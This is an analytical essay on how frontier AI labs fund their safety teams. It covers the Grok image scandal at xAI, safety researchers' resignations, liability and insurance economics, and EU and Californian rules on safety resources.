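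A large parent company also changes the budget rule. A serious Gemini failure could damage trust in Google's search engine, email and advertising business, so Alphabet has more to lose than a company with one product. But a fine that would ruin a start-up is trivial for Alphabet.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years negotiating with Google for greater legal independence and had failed. DeepMind's safety staff ultimately answer to executives who are also responsible for Alphabet's profits.

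Google joined Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in the pilot study behind the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which METR, an outside evaluator, assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. xAI did not take part, and METR did not explain why in its summary.

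### xAI and the Grok images

xAI makes the Grok chatbot and has owned X since 2025. In late December 2025 and January 2026, people used Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. An entry in the OECD's incident database, *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026), puts the total at more than a million images, some of them involving minors. Software generated the entry from press coverage, so the total is only a rough guide.

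The Washington Post reported that safety teams at X repeatedly told management, in meetings and messages, that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. A lack of information therefore can't explain the failure.

More reviewers would not have solved the problem either. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* gives a peak rate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour, which would have left three people checking by hand 1.6 seconds for each image. Someone with authority over the product had to change the model or remove the feature.

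xAI had also been losing safety staff. Intelligibberish, a small website, reports that the head of product safety and two other people with safety roles announced their departures in the weeks before the scandal, without giving reasons. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, later sued the company, claiming it had fired him in September 2025 for complaining about Grok's safety. He says he was about to give a presentation on the subject to xAI's leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). A court has yet to test that allegation. If it is true, the company removed a warning as well as an employee.

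Jimmy Ba, an xAI cofounder who led both research and safety, left in February 2026, a day after another cofounder. Fortune counted at least six other researchers who had left within a few weeks. Musk said some departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* cites former employees who said they were disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and its lack of safety standards. One said Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. The former employees were also frustrated that Grok had not caught up with its rivals, so the departures can't all count as protests over safety.

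xAI was slow to respond to the scandal. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported on 2 January that it could not reach the company for comment and had found no official acknowledgement. A widely shared "apology" was text that Grok had generated at a user's request. In mid-January X announced that it had blocked Grok's account on the platform from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The company added this block within weeks, which suggests it could have done so before the scandal.

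xAI was smaller than OpenAI, and a smaller lab might reasonably have fewer safety staff. But even a lab a quarter of the size of a rival with 24 people on such a team would need six to match its share. xAI faced much the same competition as the other labs and had fewer safety staff, so competition can't be the whole explanation. Its managers made a choice.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and was not on a safety team. His resignation is therefore better evidence of how people building the models saw the risks than of safety teams' funding.

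Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but felt "locked in a race to get there first". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Another team leader, Samuel Marks, wrote in a personal capacity that companies kept developing AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The fact that staff can say this publicly and keep their jobs reflects well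 on Anthropic's openness, but it doesn't mean they have enough resources.

Joe Benton is a better source on safety work because he was on Anthropic's safety team. He left to join METR about two weeks before Coxon's announcement. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face partly through luck.

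Benton's explanation is consistent with xAI's record. Competition gives every lab a reason to spend less on safety than it otherwise would, but each lab's leaders decide how much less. Even a lab that does much more safety work than xAI can therefore be doing too little.

### Whether safety staff should leave or stay

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urges safety-minded employees to quit. He argues that the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the goal of shipping the next model. He also says company leaders have often spoken about the danger without doing enough about it. Bengio has an interest in persuading them, because he is recruiting for LawZero, his non-profit AI lab, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million.

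Bengio accepts that there are reasons to stay at a lab, the main one being that employees have far more information and resources than the public. Safety researchers at a lab can study unreleased models and change how the company trains them. Some people have joined labs to do such work. Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

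The choice depends partly on who would take the job next. Let S be the good a researcher does inside the lab, R the good a replacement would do there, and W the good the researcher could do elsewhere. Leaving does more good when

W > S − R.

Suppose a researcher's safety work at the lab is worth 10 (S), a replacement's would be worth 7 (R), and the researcher's work in a new job would be worth 5 (W), in arbitrary units. If the researcher leaves, the lab loses 3 and the world gains 5 from the new job, so leaving is better. If the lab can't find a replacement, it loses 10, so staying is better. When many researchers leave at once, good replacements are harder to find, so each departure does more damage to the lab's safety work.

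Bengio would probably say S is smaller than safety staff think. Research that makes a model more reliable can also help the company launch it sooner, as human feedback did, and a respected safety team may reassure customers and regulators about a race they would otherwise resist. If those effects are large enough, S could be negative. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities and can get a launch delayed has a stronger reason to stay than someone whose work mostly makes the product more pleasant to use.

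A mass departure could put pressure on a lab in a way that one resignation wouldn't, but employees have collective influence only while they still work there. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. If the most worried employees leave first, those who remain may be less willing to sign the next letter or object to a launch.

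Benton's move to an evaluator that works with the labs is a compromise. He gives up some influence over training but can criticise the companies as an outsider. At Anthropic, though, he and his new colleagues will see only what the company agrees to show them.

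## Laws that require companies to fund safety work

A law could require labs to open their records to evaluators and give their safety teams enough staff and chips, instead of leaving both decisions to executives. A simpler law would make companies pay for the harm they cause and let them set their own safety budgets, but it would work only if they could afford to pay.

### When a company cannot pay for the harm

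Suppose a company worth $100 million runs a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year. But a court can't collect more than the company has, so the company expects to pay only $1 million. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

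In the model that Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, uses, an owner chooses the level of care that minimises

x + p(x) × min(y, h),

where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, y is what the owner can pay and h is the harm. Once the harm exceeds the owner's assets, making it larger or smaller changes nothing. A company worth $100 million therefore saves no money by reducing the damage from a possible disaster from $1 billion to $200 million. Safety staff who work on containing accidents will find their budgets especially hard to defend.

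This problem matters more for catastrophic AI risk than for ordinary consumer harm. Meta could afford its settlement over young users, and it had warning from years of complaints and lawsuits. An AI catastrophe could cost more than any company is worth and might happen without smaller cases first. A lab worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage would be in the same position as the company in the example. A large enough disaster might also leave no working court to hear a lawsuit.

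Shavell's model includes only financial incentives. Executives also don't want to destroy their companies or die in a catastrophe, so they have a reason to be careful even if no court forces them to be. But each of them may believe that a rival will take the same risk if they don't.

Whether a company funds a safety team can also depend on the type of liability it faces. Suppose a team would cut the company's yearly risk of causing $100 million in harm from 1% to 0.5%. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was, so the team saves it $500,000 a year on average. Under negligence law, a company that took proper care owes nothing, so the team saves the full $1 million if courts accept it as proper care. A team costing $800,000 a year would therefore be worth funding under negligence law but not under strict liability. This advantage depends on courts knowing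 how much care is enough, which is far from settled for frontier AI.

### What compulsory insurance would change

A law could require the company to insure itself for the full $1 billion. A fair premium would be $10 million a year, so the company would have to account for the whole expected harm before starting the project. Whether it would also fund a safety team depends on what the insurer can see. In this table, the team costs $2 million a year and again halves the risk.

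| Insurance | What the team saves the company each year | Does the company fund it? |
|---|---|---|
| None, under strict liability | $0.5 million | No |
| Full cover, and the insurer can judge the team's work | $5 million | Yes |
| Full cover, and the insurer can't judge it | Nothing | No |

In the last case, the premium is the same with or without the team, and the insurer pays for any accident. The company then has even less reason to be careful than when it risked losing its own $100 million. Shavell mentions an insurer that can't tell how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. An AI lab's insurer could easily confirm that the lab had bought monitoring software, but it would struggle to find out whether evaluators had enough time or managers had listened to them.

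To set a sensible price, an insurer would need the kind of access METR has at Anthropic. It would also have leverage that METR lacks, because it could charge more if a lab refused to show its records.

Insurers can run out of money too. Insuring against a 1% yearly chance of $5 trillion in damage would require an annual premium of $50 billion, and no insurer could pay the claim. Compulsory insurance is therefore better suited to accidents that cost billions than to the worst disasters people fear from AI.

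Shavell (1986) considers several other remedies. A minimum level of assets would keep out companies that couldn't pay for a disaster, but it would also exclude some whose work has benefits greater than its expected harm. Courts could hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary, so Alphabet's assets could be used to pay for harm caused by Google DeepMind. Direct safety rules apply before anyone gets hurt and don't depend on a company's wealth. But their effectiveness depends on how well the regulator understands the danger, and a company that follows them still doesn't pay for the harm that remains. Shavell suggests that a combination would work best because each remedy is imperfect.

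### Compliance officers under the Digital Services Act

Article 41 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations and has "sufficient authority, stature and resources". The rule, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, applies to services with at least 45 million users in the EU.

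The head of this function must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the management body, meaning the company's top decision-makers. The head can warn that body about risks and cannot be removed without its approval. Compliance officers must make sure that the company identifies its risks and takes reasonable measures against them. They also organise the yearly independent audit.

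Such a manager could have bypassed the vice president in charge of integrity and taken Facebook's 2020 dispute over studying election denial directly to the top of the company. But Article 41 gives this access to compliance officers, not to the safety staff who find the problems.

The article also requires the management body to ensure "adequate resources" for managing the risks, and those resources should include safety teams. The article sets no minimum for staff or money and doesn't mention compute. Executives decide what is adequate unless the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, disagrees.

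*The Commission takes the lead*, an overview by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, counts two fines under the Act and finds that the Commission has focused on risk assessment and transparency. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

Other cases have not reached a final decision or have ended with commitments from the company. The European Commission's November news summary included a preliminary finding against TikTok (European Commission, 2026). The Commission also preliminarily found that Temu had breached the Digital Services Act over illegal products on its shopping site (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). Meta agreed to make it easier for users to report posts and challenge its decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts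 Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

None of these announcements describes a penalty for an underfunded compliance function. The scam-advertising case against Meta comes closest to a dispute about resources, but the Commission based its demand for better-resourced reviewers on how many scam ads users saw. That is probably easier to prove than a claim that a department is too small.

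Meta disbanded its China anti-scam team in late 2024, more than a year after Article 41 began to apply to the company. This was not necessarily a breach, because the team's work was global and the law concerns risks in Europe. The article protects the head of compliance from dismissal but gives no similar protection to a team of engineers.

### Staff, money, information and compute in the EU code

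The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", the large-scale harms that such models could cause. A voluntary code describes one way to comply. Commitment 8 of its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires the management bodies of companies that sign to oversee the resources given to the people responsible for these risks. Those resources must include staff, money, access to information and compute. This comes closer to a required safety budget than Article 41 does.

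The list covers most of what safety teams say they lack, except time before launch. It gives no amounts and requires resources to be "appropriate", which the code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. The code does give a regulator something to check, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could check its 2023 pledge of a percentage of its compute. The code concerns risks from a company's own models, so it might not protect long-term research like that of OpenAI's Superalignment team.

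The code is more specific about who should do what. It describes a structure that regulators will presume to be good enough:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees the work.
- The executives who run research and products manage the risks their work creates.
- A different executive, who doesn't run research or products, monitors them.
- An internal auditor or similar person checks the whole system and reports to the board.

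In July 2026 OpenAI put all its safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety. Under the code's model, she could manage the risks but couldn't also be the executive who monitors how well she manages them. OpenAI could give the monitoring role to someone else, or argue that a different structure works equally well.

The code also describes signs of a healthy "risk culture", such as staff who feel able to raise concerns and a company that doesn't retaliate against people who report risks to the authorities. It is less clear whether this would help an employee who shared information with a private evaluator, as one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed says he did.

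Companies may want more guidance on how much funding is enough. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8 but focuses on the division of responsibilities, which the Commission thinks most needs clarification. It covers the resource rule in less depth.

The *Code of Practice* (2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that, under the Act, only companies that follow official technical standards are formally presumed to comply. Companies that don't sign the code must still meet the Act's requirements, and GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the code informs how the Commission judges their alternative ways of complying.

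The Commission's AI Office checks compliance. A company that signs must give it an unredacted safety report by the time a model goes on sale, except where national security law forbids this. The company must keep records of its key decisions about risk and show them to the office on request. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. It doesn't have to send regular figures on safety staff or compute.

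The Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the AI Act on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their safety duties. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

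By early December, the most visible enforcement of the EU AI Act was still a set of questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were asked about their recent safety incidents and what they had changed in response. It also summarises an open letter in which campaigners and researchers warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results.

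The regulator may itself need more resources. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped to write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to Gao (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* reports that the Commission has also been criticised for the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026). An AI Office with too few technical staff would find it hard to judge whether a lab is adequately staffed.

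### California's disclosure law and Facebook's privacy order

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who warn about catastrophic danger. They must describe how they will make sure the framework is followed, but the law doesn't specify how much they must spend.

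A company that publishes a false statement about following its framework can face a penalty. A lab that promised its safety team a certain amount of compute and didn't provide it might therefore break the law, while a lab that promised nothing would not face this risk.

SB 53's whistleblower protection may do more to protect safety staff than to increase their budgets. An evaluator who believes that a model poses a catastrophic danger can tell California's attorney general, and the company can't lawfully punish her for reporting it. A complaint that her team needs five more people probably wouldn't be protected unless she could connect it to a specific danger or a violation of the law.

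The US Federal Trade Commission's 2019 order on Facebook's privacy programme goes much further but covers only one company and one subject. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty and agreed to review new products for privacy risks. It had to appoint compliance officers whom only an independent committee of its board could remove. This protects compliance staff better than Article 41 does, because the management body under Article 41 can include the executives whom the compliance head might criticise.

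Mark Zuckerberg also had to certify regularly that Facebook was following the programme, and a false certification could expose him personally to civil and criminal penalties. Shavell lists criminal liability among the remedies for people who wouldn't be careful if only their assets were at stake. Facebook could easily pay a fine, but Zuckerberg would have to serve any prison sentence himself.

| Rule | Who it covers | What the company must provide | Who checks |
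|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 41 | The largest platforms and search engines in the EU | Independent compliance staff, adequate resources, access to top management | European Commission and outside auditors |
| EU code, Commitment 8 | Developers of the most capable models that sign it | Appropriate staff, money, information and compute | AI Office |
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | A published framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | California's attorney general |
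| 2019 privacy order | Facebook, now Meta | A privacy programme, compliance officers, an independent board committee | Outside assessor and the Federal Trade Commission |

The order seems to have led Meta to spend heavily on privacy. The company said in January 2025 that it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme since 2019. As with Facebook's $13 billion for safety and security, the company chose what to count, and the total doesn't show how much privacy improved. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission accused Meta of failing to comply fully with the order and said that the outside assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the programme. Meta called the accusation a political stunt.

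### Whether paperwork displaces safety work

In *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*, Danielle Citron and Ari Waldman argue that trust and safety work is changing from a broad effort to make platforms healthier into a narrower effort to comply with the law, and that paperwork has replaced collaboration. They do not think the field is collapsing, despite the layoffs.

*Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?* (Jackson, 2025) summarises the history of platform moderation. Section 230 shielded American platforms from liability but didn't specify how to moderate, so they developed their own rules, copied one another, and responded to pressure from users, journalists and advertisers. Newer laws such as the Digital Services Act require companies to document what they do. Citron and Waldman worry that compliance specialists will try to satisfy the law instead of making platforms safer. They see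 the growing number of companies selling compliance tools as a sign of this change.

Meta's record on scam ads suggests that a company can produce the required reports without solving the problems they describe. The European Commission provisionally found that Meta's first four annual risk assessments for Facebook and Instagram identified the danger from these ads, yet it remained largely unchanged. The reports were still useful because they helped the Commission argue that Meta had known about the risk for years.

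However, compliance work can't explain the cuts at X, which had lost most of its safety engineers by the end of May 2023, about three months before the Digital Services Act's main duties applied to the largest platforms. Jackson similarly objects that recent harms, including hate speech and sexual images made without consent, came from companies that didn't seem to care about the consequences. He also thinks Citron and Waldman pay too little attention to politics.

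Politics and cost-cutting may explain why a company employs fewer safety staff, while compliance affects what the remaining staff do. To measure how much compliance displaces other safety work, researchers could compare the hours safety staff spent on investigations, engineering and documentation before and after a law took effect. They could also check whether the law led the company to hire more people.

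How a law measures success probably matters a great deal. Taiwan's penalty for each unverified scam ad gave Meta a reason to remove ads, since a well-written report wouldn't reduce the penalty. An auditor who reads only a company's procedures rewards the company for having good ones, but can find out whether they work by also drawing a random sample of posts or model answers.

Citron and Waldman also want a union to strengthen the position of trust and safety workers. A union could give moderators and policy staff some of the leverage that OpenAI's best-paid researchers already have. Jackson likes the idea but expects it to be difficult, because the National Labor Relations Board, which handles American union disputes, has been weakened.

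### Protection when profits fall

The best reply to the paperwork objection is that a legal duty can keep a team alive in a bad year, because it gives the company's lawyers their own reason to oppose a cut. Consider a team of 100 that a company would cut in half whenever profits fell. Suppose a legal duty limits the cut to ten people but takes some of the remaining staff away from their usual work to write reports. (These figures are invented.)

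| Legal duty | Staff reducing harm in a good year | Staff reducing harm in a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 |
| Duty that needs 20 people for paperwork | 80 | 70 |
| Duty that needs 10 people for paperwork | 90 | 80 |

If paperwork takes 20 people, the law increases the average number of people working to reduce harm only if more than half of all years are bad. If it takes 10, more than a quarter of years must be bad. The true thresholds are probably lower, because a company can't rebuild an experienced team as soon as profits recover. Simpler reporting rules would let more of the same team work on safety.

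This protection depends on how much the company expects to pay for breaking the law. If cutting a team would save Meta $50 million, a 0.4% chance of paying the maximum fine under the Digital Services Act, about $12 billion, would cancel the saving. OpenAI has annual revenue of more than $40 billion, so its maximum fine under the AI Act is at least $1.2 billion, and a chance of about 4% would cancel the same saving. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so even certain penalties would cancel the saving only if the cut led to at least 50 violations.

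Regulators rarely impose the maximum penalty, and they would first have to prove that the smaller team was inadequate. Meta's privacy order has not prevented all cuts. In October 2025 the company laid off some of the staff who reviewed its products for privacy and other risks, and said that automated checks could do more of the work. That may be true for routine reviews, but a regulator would need to compare the problems that the reviewers and the software each caught to know whether the change had weakened the programme.

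Regulators could start by demanding the figures that companies rarely publish, as Australia's online safety commissioner did with X. The AI Office could ask each lab how much compute its safety staff requested and received over the past year, how many days they had to test each model, and who turned down their requests for more.
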